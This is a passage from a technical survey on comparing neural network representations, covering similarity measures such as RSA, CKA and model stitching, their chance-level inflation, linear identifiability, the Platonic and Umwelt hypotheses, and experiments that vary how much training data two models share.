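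Mutual nearest neighbours is more local. For each input i, the researcher finds its k nearest neighbours among the other inputs in each model, N_X(i) and N_Y(i), and measures the overlap:

mutual nearest neighbours = average over i of |N_X(i) ∩ N_Y(i)| / k

A score of 0.4 with k = 10 means that an input has, on average, four of its ten nearest neighbours in common between the models. This measure is symmetric too, and it ignores both the order of the neighbours and everything beyond them. Two models could arrange their clusters of related inputs quite differently and still score 1. (In the survey by Lu and colleagues, "mutual nearest neighbours" means something else, namely pairs of vectors from two sets that are each among the other's nearest neighbours. That requires distances between the two sets, so the models must already share a space.)

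### Near and distant inputs

With 10,000 sentences, RSA compares almost 50 million pairs, most of them sentences with little in common. A high score could therefore mean only that both models place sentences about football far from sentences about chemistry. *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models* (Wu and Khosla, 2026) introduces a version of RSA that can be restricted to nearby pairs. When restricted, it keeps a pair only if one sentence is among the other's k nearest neighbours in at least one of the two models.

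They applied it to 16 language models, from BERT to Mistral-7B, using two collections of 10,000 sentences from the web. The average score was about 0.10 when they kept only each sentence's 50 nearest neighbours, about 0.31 with the nearest 2,000, and about 0.53 over all pairs. The definition alone does not make the score rise as more neighbours are included. In a simulation where the clusters moved but kept their internal arrangement, the local score was 1.00 and the global score was 0.14.

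However, the scores of 0.10 and 0.53 have different chance levels. If two models were unrelated, nearly every pair this method kept would be close in one model and at an ordinary distance in the other, which would produce a strongly negative correlation. The local score of 0.10 is therefore further above chance than it looks. Distances between near neighbours also cover a narrow range, so a little noise can scramble their order. Wu and Khosla found the same pattern using gradual weights based on both models' distances, which avoids the difference in chance levels. The models are probably less similar in their distances between close neighbours than in their broad layout, but the size of the gap is uncertain.

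Wu and Khosla also show how much the score depends on the kind of text. When both models read the same altered text, RSA was 0.38 for shuffled lists of content words, 0.34 for "jabberwocky" sentences (which keep their grammar but have invented content words), and 0.31 for lists of invented words. Natural sentences scored highest, and replacing a single noun, verb or adjective with an invented word left RSA at about 0.48.

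In a separate experiment, only one of the two models received the altered text. RSA fell from 0.47 to 0.22 when the words were in random order and to 0.21 for word lists, but only to 0.44 for paraphrases. The alterations ranked in the same order when Wu and Khosla fitted linear maps and rotations on the original sentences and then applied them to the altered ones. The small drop for paraphrases suggests that careful translations might serve as pairs for models trained on different languages, although all of these sentences were in English.

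The score stayed almost the same when one model read "The president advised the doctor" and the other read the same sentence with the two people swapped, but adding or removing a negation lowered it from 0.43 to 0.18. Much of the agreement on ordinary sentences must therefore come from the words they contain.

This makes it harder to choose test text for two models with different training data. A cardiology report may be unfamiliar to the newspaper model, much as a jabberwocky sentence is to both models. A low score on such text could reflect that unfamiliarity as much as any difference in how the two models represent ordinary language.

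### Inflation from width and depth

Some similarity scores are well above zero even for models that have nothing in common. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, trace this to the width (number of dimensions) of the representations and the number of layers that researchers compare.

CKA compares two tables, one for each model, of the dot products between the model's vectors for every pair of inputs. If the vectors are random and have many dimensions, different inputs are nearly perpendicular, so both tables have large numbers on the diagonal and small ones elsewhere. The tables match because every input is similar to itself in both models. For n inputs and d dimensions of independent noise, CKA is roughly d/(n + d). With 1,024 inputs, that is about 0.5 for models with 1,024 dimensions and 0.8 for models with 4,096. Real representations usually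 concentrate their variance in fewer directions, which lowers the score expected by chance, but that score still tends to rise with the number of dimensions.

The chance level for mutual nearest neighbours is k/(n − 1), whatever the width. With ten neighbours and 1,024 inputs, it is about 0.01.

Reporting only the best score across layers inflates the results for deeper models. Researchers often don't know which layers of two models correspond, so they score every pair of layers and report the highest score. Two 12-layer models have 144 pairs, and two 32-layer models have 1,024. The maximum of a larger set of noisy scores tends to be higher, so deeper models can look more alike just because they have more pairs to compare.

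The remedy is to measure the floor directly. Gröger and colleagues shuffle the rows of one model's matrix, so that each input is paired with the wrong vector, and compute the score again. They repeat this many times (200 in their simulations) and take the value τ that only 5% of the shuffled scores exceed. The calibrated score is

max(0, (s − τ) / (1 − τ))

where s is the original score. A CKA of 0.60 with a τ of 0.50 becomes 0.20. If the reported score is a maximum over layers, they apply each shuffle to all layers at once and take the maximum again, so that τ includes the benefit of searching.

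Gröger and colleagues then re-examined evidence for the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, using 204 pairs of an image model and a language model and 1,024 images with accompanying text. Calibration reduced the correlation between CKA and the language model's capability from 0.86 to 0.45. For a similarity score based on Procrustes, the correlation fell from 0.89 to 0.39, and for mutual nearest neighbours it stayed near 0.85. The calibrated CKA correlation is still some way from zero, but they conclude that the global convergence largely disappears and that more capable models increasingly agree on which inputs are neighbours.

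This need not contradict Wu and Khosla, who found more agreement globally than locally. They compared near and distant inputs within each pair of models, while Gröger and colleagues measured how agreement changes as models become more capable, and a low score can still rise steadily. The local measures also differ, since two models can have the same ten neighbours for an input but rank their distances differently.

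*From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) gives a more general account, placing the criteria for alignment in a single lattice, an ordering in which some criteria are stronger than others. On this account, the Platonic Representation Hypothesis claims agreement at the top of the lattice, but its evidence comes from neighbour overlap, near the bottom. Two geometries can have matching neighbours without matching in any larger structure, although a full match guarantees that the neighbours match.

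Experiments on training data usually compare models with the same architecture, so width and depth inflate every score by a similar amount. This inflation can still make a large effect of the data look small. If the floor is 0.8, all the effects of the data have to fit between 0.8 and 1.

### Stitching that succeeds for the wrong reasons

A low stitching penalty seems like stronger evidence than a high CKA, because the stitched model works. Balogh and Jelasity (2024), in *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*, tested this in a setting where the correct answer was known. They trained ten small ResNets (convolutional networks) and ten small vision transformers on CIFAR-10, a set of photographs in ten classes, changing only the random seed within each architecture. For every layer, they checked whether each measure rated that layer as most similar to itself, and whether it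 identified the corresponding layer of another network.

| Measure | Layer itself, ResNet | Layer itself, transformer | Corresponding layer, ResNet | Corresponding layer, transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 100% | 100% | 96.1% | 34.8% |
| Least squares, scored by distance | 100% | 100% | 92.5% | 25.2% |
| Least squares, scored by accuracy | 100% | 100% | 66.4% | 11.9% |
| Procrustes distance | 100% | 100% | 19.2% | 18.3% |
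| Stitching layer trained on the task | 63.8% | 24.2% | 35.3% | 10.0% |

Guessing would score 12.5% for the ResNets, which have eight such layers, and 8.3% for the transformers, which have 12. The trained stitching layer therefore did little better than guessing at finding the corresponding layer of another transformer. Even within a single network, it often rated a different layer as more similar to a given layer than that layer was to itself. The stitching layer started from the least-squares solution, which passed the test every time, so training on the task caused the failure. Balogh and Jelasity's explanation is that such training tends to produce vectors unlike any of the target model's own.

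Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, successfully stitched together classifiers with very different biases, and models trained on different tasks and different types of data. They could even stitch random noise into image classifiers, provided that the noise was clustered. Clusters are probably enough because the stitching layer only has to map each one to the region of the right class.

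This can happen with the newspaper and medical models. Suppose B's upper layers use feature 3 to identify texts about illness, and texts about illness also tend to be political in the data used to train the stitching layer. The stitching layer can then write feature 2 into the coordinate where B represents feature 3. B's upper layers give the right answers and the penalty is small, even though the models share no information about illness.

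Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2026), in *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, built such a case. They trained a model on CIFAR-10 images with an added pixel pattern whose colour revealed the class. Models trained this way did barely better than guessing on ordinary images. Yet when they stitched the deep layers of this model into a normal classifier, using images with the pattern, the stitched model agreed closely with the normal classifier. Fitting the stitching layer to the target's vectors instead of the task did not prevent this, so the method that Balogh and Jelasity prefer does not fully solve the problem either.

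Their remedy is to change the images used to train the stitching layer. For each training image, they start from random noise and adjust it until the source model maps it to almost the same vector as the original. The stitching layer then has to reproduce the target model's response to this altered noise. If both models rely on the same features, the target should respond to the noise much as it does to the original image. If the source relied only on a coloured pixel, the noise needs to reproduce only that pixel's effect, so there is no reason to expect the target to classify it as a cat.

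Athanasiadis and colleagues tried this on four source models: the target itself, a copy with another seed, a copy that first learned without labels, and the model trained on the coloured pixels. Agreement with the target fell more sharply for each successive model, and for the pixel model it quickly dropped to chance. The method works only if the stitching layer learns from the target's responses. When the layer learned from the correct labels instead, the altered images made little difference. *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations* had found that these two goals gave very similar results, but on ordinary images.

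This is the most convincing test of stitching so far, but the experiments cover only image classifiers, and there is no independent measure of true similarity to check it against. The test is also strict, because two networks trained on the same photographs can still differ in which noise images they classify as a cat. The right baseline is therefore the score for a copy of the network trained with a different seed.

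### What a data experiment needs

A second model trained on the same data with a different seed provides the same-data baseline, which is the practical ceiling for any of these measures. For example, a researcher comparing the effects of newspapers and medical journals could train two models on the journals with different seeds and a third on the newspapers. All three should have the same architecture and amount of training text. She uses one medical model as the target and fits a map to it from each of the other two, with the same map-fitting data and test inputs. The only systematic difference between the two scores is then the source model's training data. A second newspaper model would allow the same comparison in the other direction, which matters because most of the measures based on a map are asymmetric. Training with several seeds on each corpus would show whether the gap between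 the scores is larger than the usual variation between runs.

Researchers can estimate the floor, which is the score for representations of unrelated inputs, by shuffling the pairs and repeating the whole procedure on them, including any search over layers. Gröger and colleagues warn that their guarantees fail if the inputs form groups, unless the shuffling stays within each group. If a test set contains both newspaper articles and journal papers, researchers should therefore shuffle each kind of text separately. Otherwise, models that can only distinguish newspapers from journals would score above the floor.

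Untrained networks are the other control, because two networks can agree for reasons that don't depend on training. Texts that share words, for example, may get similar vectors even from random weights. *Barycentric alignment* scored how consistently groups of models represent each input. The scores from trained and untrained networks were largely unrelated for images but weakly positively correlated for language models. For stitching, untrained networks also show how much the stitching layer learns by itself, and *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) recommends using them this way. Bansal and colleagues ran this check and found a high penalty for an untrained source network, especially in the later layers.

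A ceiling and a floor make the score for different training data easier to interpret. If the same-data baseline has an R² of 0.70, the higher of the two floors is 0.10, and the newspaper model has an R² of 0.50, then the newspaper model's score is two-thirds of the way from the floor to the ceiling.

The map should be scored separately on each model's domain, using inputs that were not used to fit it. Newspaper articles hardly vary in how clinical they are (variances of 4, 1 and 0 in the table), and on them the map from the newspaper model to the medical model has an R² of 1.0. On journal papers (variances of 1, 0 and 4), the same map scores 0.2. The same-data baseline should also be measured on each kind of text, since a map between two medical models may score lower on one kind than the other.

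## Why separately trained models can be related by a linear map

Ordinary training does not reward a network for matching another, so the success of fitted maps needs an explanation. For the last hidden layer, a proof shows that a linear map must exist, under assumptions that real models meet only roughly. The proof also offers initial hints about which differences in training data should matter. For lower layers, and for models trained on very different data, researchers have only competing hypotheses.

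### Equal predictions imply a linear map

Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, consider models that compute the probability of an output y for an input x as

p(y|x) = exp(f(x)·g(y)) / Σ exp(f(x)·g(y′))

where the sum runs over all possible outputs y′. Here f(x) is the representation in the last hidden layer, a vector of M numbers, and g(y) is another vector of M numbers that the model learns for each output. In a language model, x is the text so far and y is the next token (a word or part of a word). GPT-2, GPT-3 and BERT have this form, and so do ordinary image classifiers, which learn one g(y) for each class.

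Suppose that a second model, with f′ and g′, gives exactly the same probabilities. For any two outputs a and b, dividing p(a|x) by p(b|x) cancels the sum, and taking logarithms gives

log p(a|x) − log p(b|x) = f(x)·(g(a) − g(b))

The left-hand side, the log-odds of a over b, is the same for both models. Therefore

f′(x)·(g′(a) − g′(b)) = f(x)·(g(a) − g(b))

This equation fixes f′(x) along only one direction. Roeder and colleagues therefore take M pairs of outputs and use the M difference vectors as the columns of a matrix, L for the first model and L′ for the second. The M equations together are

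L′ᵀf′(x) = Lᵀf(x)

and if L′ has an inverse,

f′(x) = Wf(x), with W = (L′ᵀ)⁻¹Lᵀ

W depends only on the output vectors, so the same matrix works for every input. If L is invertible too, so is W, and the map works in both directions.

The earlier example with "cat" at (2, 1) in model A shows why the result gives a general linear map rather than just a rotation. Suppose A's difference vectors for two pairs of outputs are (1, 0) and (0, 1). Its log-odds for "cat" are then 2 and 1. In the stretched version of model B, "cat" is at (−1, 6). If B's difference vectors are (0, 1/3) and (−1, 0), its log-odds are also 2 and 1. B's output vectors have shrunk along the stretched direction to compensate, so the stretch can't be detected from the predictions.

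The proof needs all of the following:

- Both models have the form above, and g(y) depends only on the output, not on the input.
- Both have M dimensions in the last hidden layer and choose among the same outputs.
- Their predictions agree exactly, for every output, on all the inputs that the map is meant to cover.
- Some set of M output pairs has linearly independent difference vectors in both models. Roeder and colleagues call this the diversity condition.

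The diversity condition requires at least M + 1 outputs, where M is the number of dimensions in the representation. GPT-2 easily has enough, with about 50,000 tokens and about a thousand dimensions, but many image classifiers have too few. Ten classes provide only nine independent differences, so if the last hidden layer has 512 dimensions, the predictions leave 503 of them undetermined. Two classifiers could then agree on every image while differing arbitrarily in those 503 dimensions.

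The proof also doesn't cover earlier layers, since two networks can compute the same f(x) in different ways. Roeder and colleagues compared the four sizes of GPT-2 on about 2,000 sentences, using CCA on the main directions of variation. The last layers correlated much more strongly across models than three earlier layers did. The theorem would predict this result, although the four models have different widths, which violates one of its assumptions. Interpretability researchers often work with middle layers, for which no comparable theorem is available.

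### What a change of data does to ideal models

Training data affect this argument only through the models' predictions. Roeder and colleagues do not prove the inference that follows, which is about ideal models that exactly reproduce the true frequencies in their training data.

Training minimises the average loss over the inputs. For each input x, the loss is lowest when the model's p(y|x) equals how often y accompanies x in the data. A different mix of inputs changes how much each x counts in the average, but not the best prediction for any x. If one collection of photographs shows mostly indoor scenes and another mostly outdoor ones, and the same people label both by the same rule, the ideal classifiers for the two collections make the same predictions. Given enough classes, a linear map then relates their latent spaces exactly.

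Three further conditions apply. Both collections must contain every kind of input on which the models should agree, because training does not constrain their predictions elsewhere. The networks must also be flexible enough to predict correctly on every input at once. Otherwise they will make errors on some inputs, and the mix of inputs determines which ones. Finally, the answers must be uncertain to some degree. If every photograph has one certain label, the loss keeps falling as the vectors grow longer, so no ideal model exists. The argument therefore suits language, where many next words are possible, better than image classification.

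Some changes to the answers only add a constant term to the map. Suppose the ratio of dogs to cats is three times higher in one collection, but the dogs and cats look the same in both. The log-odds of "dog" over "cat" then rise by log 3 for every photograph. Adding a constant like this to each of the M equations changes the solution to f′(x) = Wf(x) + b, the usual form of a fitted map.

If the change in the answers depends on the input, there may be no linear map. After "The patient was", a newspaper might continue with "rushed" and a medical journal with "randomised", but both might continue a sentence about the weather in the same way, so no single constant corrects for the difference. Coarser labels cause a similar problem. A model that distinguishes only animals from objects must compute the log-odds of the summed probabilities of all the animal classes, which is generally not a linear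 function of the ten-class model's representation.

### Nearly equal predictions are not enough

Real models never make exactly the same predictions. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) proves that even when two models' predictions are close, their representations need not be nearly linearly related.

In two dimensions, the construction places output vectors of length ρ in different directions around a circle. Each input's representation lies closest in direction to the vector of its most likely output, so the representations form clusters around the circle. A second model assigns the same vectors to the outputs in a shuffled order, and each cluster moves with its output. As ρ grows, the two models' predictions converge because, for each input, both models give almost all the probability to the same output. The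 representations don't change as ρ grows, and for some shuffles no linear map turns one model's representations into the other's.

Nielsen and colleagues simulated such a pair. As ρ rose from 3 to 18, the KL divergence, which measures the gap between two sets of probabilities, fell from 0.89 to 0.0001. The mean canonical correlation between the representations stayed at about 0.001, where 1 means a perfect linear relation.

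The gap arises because the KL divergence weights each output by its probability. For a photograph of a truck, making "horse" a million times less likely than "truck", rather than a thousand times, hardly changes the divergence or the training loss. But the linear map depends as much on the log-odds of improbable outputs as on those of probable ones. Two training corpora probably differ most in their rare events, so the gap matters when comparing models trained on different data.

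The experiment on real images is less conclusive. Nielsen and colleagues trained classifiers on CIFAR-10 with only two dimensions in the last hidden layer. The cluster for trucks lay between automobiles and ships in one run, and between automobiles and horses in another. The test losses were almost equal, at 1.19 and 1.18, but the mean canonical correlation was only 0.55. However, the KL divergence between the two models was about 1.1, so their predictions were not close even though they performed equally well. The arrangement of ten clusters may also change more easily in two dimensions than in a larger space.

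Nielsen and colleagues define a stricter distance between models that does guarantee similar representations when it is small enough. It compares rescaled log-probabilities, including those of improbable outputs. If the distance is at most ε, the dissimilarity of the models' M-dimensional representations, on a scale from 0 to 1, is at most 2Mε. This bound is informative only when it is below 1, which for 1,000 dimensions requires ε below 0.0005. The CIFAR-10 models were too far apart for the bound to be informative even with two dimensions.

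In practice, separately trained models are often more alike than these guarantees require, and more data and larger networks seem to increase the similarity. On an artificial classification task, Nielsen and colleagues found that wider networks had more similar predictions and representations. Roeder and colleagues trained networks to match the top and bottom halves of CIFAR-10 images, and the linear similarity between runs rose with both the number of training images and the size of the networks.

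### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, extend this observation to models with different data. They propose that networks trained with different objectives on different data, even on images in one case and text in the other, are converging to a shared statistical model of reality. The name comes from Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of real things. They give three reasons to expect convergence:

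- Fewer representations can support many tasks than can support a few, so models with broader training have fewer solutions to choose from.
- If there is a best representation, larger networks are more likely to be able to express it.
- Networks tend towards simple solutions, and Huh and colleagues suppose that this tendency grows with size.

They also give a proof for an idealised world. The world consists of discrete events, and each kind of data records every event in its own way, without losing information. The models are contrastive learners, which means that they learn to distinguish pairs of observations that occur close together from random pairs. For the best such model,

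f(a)·f(b) = log [P(a, b) / (P(a)P(b))] + c

where P(a, b) is the probability of observing a and b close together, and c is a constant. The logarithm is the pointwise mutual information of a and b. Since photographs and captions record the same events, these probabilities are the same for both, and the two models arrive at the same dot products apart from the constant. Centring removes the constant, and two sets of vectors with equal dot products differ only by a rotation. This is a stronger conclusion than Roeder and colleagues' linear map, although it applies to a narrower class of models.

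The proof applies when datasets record the same events in different forms, but not when the events themselves differ. "Heart" often occurs near "valve" in medical journals and near "broken" in newspapers, so P(a, b) differs between the two corpora, and the ideal models have different dot products. The case for convergence across domains therefore depends on the three general reasons. The first seems to work partly by making the data more similar, because a newspaper corpus that supports enough tasks will eventually include a lot of medical text.

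Some evidence suggests that models trained on different data learn similar representations. Huh and colleagues compared 78 image models that differed in architecture, objective and training set, and found that models that performed well on more tasks were more alike in which images they placed close together. They also compared image models with language models, using 1,024 images from Wikipedia and their captions. Better language models were more similar to the image models, but the highest mutual nearest-neighbour score was 0.16 out of 1. A smaller study arranged colours by how often they occur together. Photographs and text gave roughly the same arrangement, which was close to the one that people perceive.

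Huh and colleagues acknowledge that two models cannot converge if their data contain different information. For example, no photograph conveys "I believe in the freedom of speech". They suggest that how closely the models can agree is limited by the information their data share. They also exempt special-purpose systems from their claim that models converge, because a shortcut may serve such a system better than a general model of reality.

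Two philosophical critiques concern what the models are supposed to converge to. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) objects that a probability distribution over events is not itself a representation, so representations cannot converge to it. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that covariance-based similarity measures cannot determine what a representation is about. The newspaper and medical models are a practical example of this second problem, since a political feature could stand in for a clinical one as long as the two coincided in the data.

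### The Platonic evidence on larger datasets

With only 1,024 images, a model's nearest neighbours may not be very near. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison with the same 1,024 queries but searched for neighbours among up to 15 million image-text pairs. For the image model DINOv2 and the language model OpenLlama, the overlap between the ten nearest neighbours fell from 0.135 to 0.008, and the overlap for the single nearest neighbour fell from 0.058 to 0.001.

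Their example is a photograph of a car. In a small collection, its nearest neighbour in both models may be the only other car. In a large collection, the nearest neighbours are closer but no longer match, because the image model's is a car in the same pose and the language model's is a caption about the same make of car.

Scores should fall with so many more candidates, but pairs of language models and pairs of image models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 under the same enlargement. One of these pairs was DINOv2 and CLIP's image encoder, which learned from different image collections. The collapse is therefore evidence against fine-grained agreement between images and text, but not against agreement between models trained on different data of the same kind.

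When Koepke and colleagues increased the number of neighbours to 1% of the collection, the agreement between images and text stayed stable. They conclude that the two kinds of model share broad categories but arrange the details differently. Gröger and colleagues used ten neighbours out of 1,024, which is also about 1%, so the local agreement that remained after their calibration was coarse by this standard too.

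They also tested whether the reported trend had continued, using 55 language models and the original 1,024 pairs. On four benchmarks of reasoning and knowledge, the line fitted to the older models predicted the newer models' agreement with DINOv2 less accurately than a constant would have, with R² between −1.75 and −0.58. The trend partly held on the two measures closest to ordinary language modelling, with R² of 0.30 and 0.49.

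The captions may explain some of this. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues, 2026) reports that the trend continues in newer models if the captions are clean and informative. Koepke and colleagues found that longer captions increased agreement on ImageNet photographs only up to 100 to 250 words per caption. Agreement reached 83 to 92% of the level between image models when measured by CKA, but only 51 to 58% when measured by RSA. Both papers find much less agreement between image and language models than between models of the same kind.

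Subject matter also affects how well models align. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *What Matters for Cross-Modal Alignment*, tried to align image or audio models with text models without paired examples. They succeeded on COCO, a set of everyday photographs with captions, but failed on four other datasets. Medical scans were the hardest case because the directions in which scans and reports vary together accounted for the smallest share of the variance.

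### The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis

*Umwelt* is the biologist Jakob von Uexküll's term for the world as a particular animal perceives it. A bee, for example, sees ultraviolet patterns on flowers that people cannot see, but does not see red. In *The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis*, Bosch, Sommers and colleagues (2026) argue that neural networks are similarly constrained by their architecture, training data and objective, which determine what they represent, and that two networks' representations agree to the extent that these constraints overlap.

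On this view, the agreement that Huh and colleagues observed may reflect a narrow choice of models. Much of the evidence depends on ImageNet and COCO, which both consist of ordinary pictures of human surroundings. People chose what to photograph and named the categories. Models trained on such data may resemble each other because the data reflect a human point of view, whether or not that point of view gives the best representation of the world. Bosch and colleagues therefore call for comparisons of models whose training data differ much more.

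The two hypotheses also give different explanations for why models differ. Huh and colleagues write that strong models are alike and that each weak model is weak in its own way, which makes differences look like errors that better training would remove. Bosch and colleagues expect many differences to be systematic and useful. For example, a network trained to recognise dog breeds and one trained to detect tumours learn different features, but neither has a worse model of the world. If so, models trained under similar constraints should resemble each other and form clusters.

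Most of Bosch and colleagues' evidence comes from differences between species and between people, and only a little from networks. Their hypothesis is also hard to refute as it stands, because they do not rule out some universal representations, and almost any agreement could be attributed afterwards to a shared constraint. It becomes testable only if researchers specify in advance which models have overlapping constraints. Training data are a good place to start, because researchers can control how much two datasets overlap.

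### Signal, bias and noise

Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, offer a statistical account that leaves room for both agreement and systematic differences. With slightly simplified notation, their model of a representation is

f(x) = D(z(x) ⊙ m(x)) + e(x)

The vector z(x) has a 1 for each attribute present in the input and a 0 for each of the others. It is the signal and is the same for every network. The vector m(x) gives the weight a particular network attaches to each attribute, and ⊙ multiplies the two vectors entry by entry. Each column of the matrix D is the direction in which the network represents one attribute. Differences in m and D are the bias, and e(x) is the noise left by imperfect learning.

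Training data can affect every part except the signal. A medical model might give more weight to whether a text mentions symptoms, and a newspaper model to whether it mentions an election. A linear map can correct for this if each attribute's weight changes by the same factor on all inputs. The map is less accurate if the factor varies between inputs, and it cannot recover an attribute that has no weight in the source model, as when the toy medical model had no political feature. There may also be many more attributes than dimensions, in which case even the best linear map is only approximate.

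Bangachev and colleagues tested each part of the account on 30 sets of image and text representations. To test the signal, they extracted features with sparse autoencoders. An input's neighbours usually matched more closely across models when computed from these features instead of the original vectors, especially when one model processed images and the other text. To test the bias, they subtracted each model's average vector and rescaled the results to equal length, which increased agreement for every pair of models.

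Bangachev and colleagues' evidence on noise is the most directly relevant to training data. If noise comes from having too few examples of a word, it should shrink in proportion to one over the square root of the number of examples, so a word that is 100 times rarer should have ten times the error. When they compared language models with text-embedding models on common English words, agreement was higher for more frequent words and fell roughly in line with this rule. The trend persisted when they used only single-token words, or only one part of speech. However, the word frequencies were for English in general, not the models' own training data.

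Across all 435 pairs of models, agreement tended to be higher when the model with less training data had seen more images or more text. This is only a correlation, and the effect of data is hard to isolate because newer models tend to have more data and also agree more. None of the models had more than 4 billion parameters.

The account also explains why models might have the same broad neighbourhoods but different overall geometry. If bias and noise are small, inputs with enough attributes in common are close together in every model, while the exact distances depend on each model's weights. This could also explain why Koepke and colleagues found disagreement among very close neighbours, since small differences in weights can change which of two good matches ranks first.

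### Predictions for models with different data

These accounts imply different gaps between a pair of models trained on different data and the same-data baseline. Most of the predictions below are inferences, because none of these papers varied only the kind of training data.

| Account | Different inputs, same correct answers | Different labels or next-word statistics | Larger models, with more data of each kind |
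|---|---|---|---|
| Linear identifiability, for ideal models | No gap, if both datasets cover the test inputs | No linear map guaranteed | Predictions approach those of the ideal models, so the gap closes only if the correct answers are the same |
| Platonic hypothesis | Small gap | Gap between narrow models, less between general ones | Gap closes as the data cover more tasks |
| Umwelt hypothesis | Small gap where the constraints overlap | Systematic gap, with models clustering by training data | Gap remains while the constraints differ |
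| Signal, bias and noise | Gap largest for inputs that are rare in either dataset | Same attributes, but with different weights | Noise shrinks, but differences in weights can remain |

If models trained on newspaper text with different seeds consistently resemble each other more than they resemble models trained on the same amount of medical text, the gap is systematic. Training both kinds of model on more text would then show whether the gap shrinks.

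How the datasets grow also matters. If the newspaper corpus grows by adding health reporting and the medical corpus by adding health policy, both the Platonic and the Umwelt hypotheses predict that the models will become more alike. Distinguishing the hypotheses would require growing each corpus without making it more similar to the other.

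## Controlled experiments with shared, disjoint and relabelled training data

To isolate the effect of training data, researchers have to train both models themselves and change only the data. Most such experiments use small image classifiers. They suggest that two networks can learn from entirely different photographs and still be nearly interchangeable, as long as the photographs come from the same source and are sorted into the same classes. Changing the labels has a much larger effect, at least in the later layers.

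### Different examples from one source

The mildest change beyond a new random seed is to give each model its own examples from the same dataset. Bansal and colleagues did this with CIFAR-10 in 2021, training pairs of classifiers with the same architecture and stitching them together at many depths. Their stitching layer for convolutional networks was a 1×1 convolution, which applies the same linear map at every position in the image, so it could recombine features but not move them to another position.

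When two networks were trained on the same images and differed only in their random seed, stitching them together raised the error by at most about 3 percentage points. This held for every architecture the researchers tried, from a five-layer convolutional network to a vision transformer. They report a similar result for networks trained on disjoint sets of images. They conjecture that almost any two networks trained independently on samples from the same source can be stitched together at every layer with little loss, provided the architecture and data are natural.

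Balogh and Jelasity later exposed a weakness in this evidence by showing that a stitching layer trained on the task can join layers that don't correspond. A similarity score that needs no fitted map, such as CKA, is a useful check. Li, Vu and colleagues (2025) used CKA in *Exploring Causes of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models* and varied the amount of shared data gradually instead of comparing only the extremes.

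Their experiments use an overlap fraction, α. Each model trains on N examples, sharing αN with the other model and having (1 − α)N to itself. The training sets are disjoint at α = 0 and identical at α = 1, where only the seed differs and the score is the same-data baseline. Li and colleagues applied the same α within every class, which keeps the mix of classes constant, and kept N constant as well. Each model can have at most half of the available data, even at α = 1, because the dataset must have room for two disjoint sets of size N.

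They trained three kinds of model:

- ResNet-18 image classifiers learned from CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 or TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet with 200 classes.
- Autoencoders of the variational type learned from CIFAR-10.
- Small language models of the nanoGPT type learned from Shakespeare or from TinyStories, a collection of simple stories.

For each setting, they trained ten pairs of image models or six pairs of language models, with different seeds. They compared the representations that each network passes to its final output layer, then fitted a straight line to CKA as a function of α. Its slope is the estimated gain in CKA from replacing disjoint training sets with identical ones.

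CKA rose from 0.45 to 0.57 for the CIFAR-100 classifiers and from 0.49 to 0.61 for the TinyImageNet classifiers, a slope of 0.12 in both cases. For the Shakespeare language models it rose from 0.80 to 0.87, a slope of 0.07, and for the autoencoders it stayed at 0.99. The points lay close to the line for the two image classifiers but were scattered for the language models. With disjoint data, CKA was therefore about 80% of the same-data baseline for the classifiers and about 92% for the language models.

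Two CIFAR-100 classifiers trained on identical images fell 0.43 short of a perfect CKA score, and training on different images lowered the score by only another 0.12. The random seed therefore accounted for more of the disagreement than the choice of sample did. The width of the representations probably did not inflate these scores much, because Li and colleagues got almost the same range of values with a version of CKA that corrects for this bias.

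On CIFAR-10, the dataset that Bansal and colleagues used, CKA was between roughly 0.92 and 0.94 at every level of overlap. Stitching and CKA therefore both indicate that disjoint samples make little difference on this dataset. CIFAR-100 has a tenth as many images per class, so what a network learns about a class depends more on which images it is trained on. This fits Bangachev and colleagues' account that scarce examples add noise to a representation.

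The CIFAR-10 classifiers agreed little, however, on which images were closest to each other. Their mutual nearest-neighbour score was about 0.1 or less, even when both had learned from identical images. A classifier with ten classes has to separate the images into ten groups, and a high CKA may show little more than that two networks form the same groups. The labels don't specify how to arrange the images within a group, such as the cats. On CIFAR-100, where the groups are smaller and more numerous, the neighbour score was higher (about 0.20 to 0.25) although CKA was lower.

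The flat result for the autoencoders is harder to interpret. Li and colleagues suspect that the networks were too small to learn rich representations. Another possibility is that CKA could not fall much, because it gives the most weight to the directions with the most variance. In an autoencoder for photographs, these may represent properties such as overall brightness, which a network would learn from any sample of photographs.

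### Fewer examples

Bansal and colleagues also trained networks on 5,000, 10,000 and 25,000 CIFAR-10 images. They then stitched the lower layers of each to the upper layers of a network trained on 10,000 images.

Replacing the lower layers of a network trained on 10,000 images with those of a network trained on 25,000 reduced its error. Training the stitching layer does not explain the improvement, since lower layers from a 10,000-image network were also attached through a stitching layer. Bansal and colleagues point out that the experiment could easily have failed. The network trained on fewer images might have learned to detect simple things such as sky, while the other learned to detect furry ears. The weaker network's upper layers could not then have used the better features.

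In the first few layers, all the source networks worked about equally well, but in the middle layers, performance fell quickly as the number of training images decreased. Bansal and colleagues conclude that some layers need far more data than others. To test this, they trained a network on 5,000 images, froze its first and last few layers, and retrained only the layers between them on the full 50,000. The result was within two or three percentage points of a network trained on the full set (the main text and the appendix give slightly different figures).

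Between the networks trained on 5,000 and 25,000 images, CKA fell as low as 0 in some layers, even though stitching showed an improvement there. The two results are compatible, although Bansal and colleagues see the disagreement as a failing of CKA. A linear stitching layer cannot create information about an image, so the improvement shows that the better network's features contain something the weaker network's upper layers can use. It doesn't show that the rest of the two representations match, and the low CKA suggests that much of it does not.

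### Different classes and different corpora

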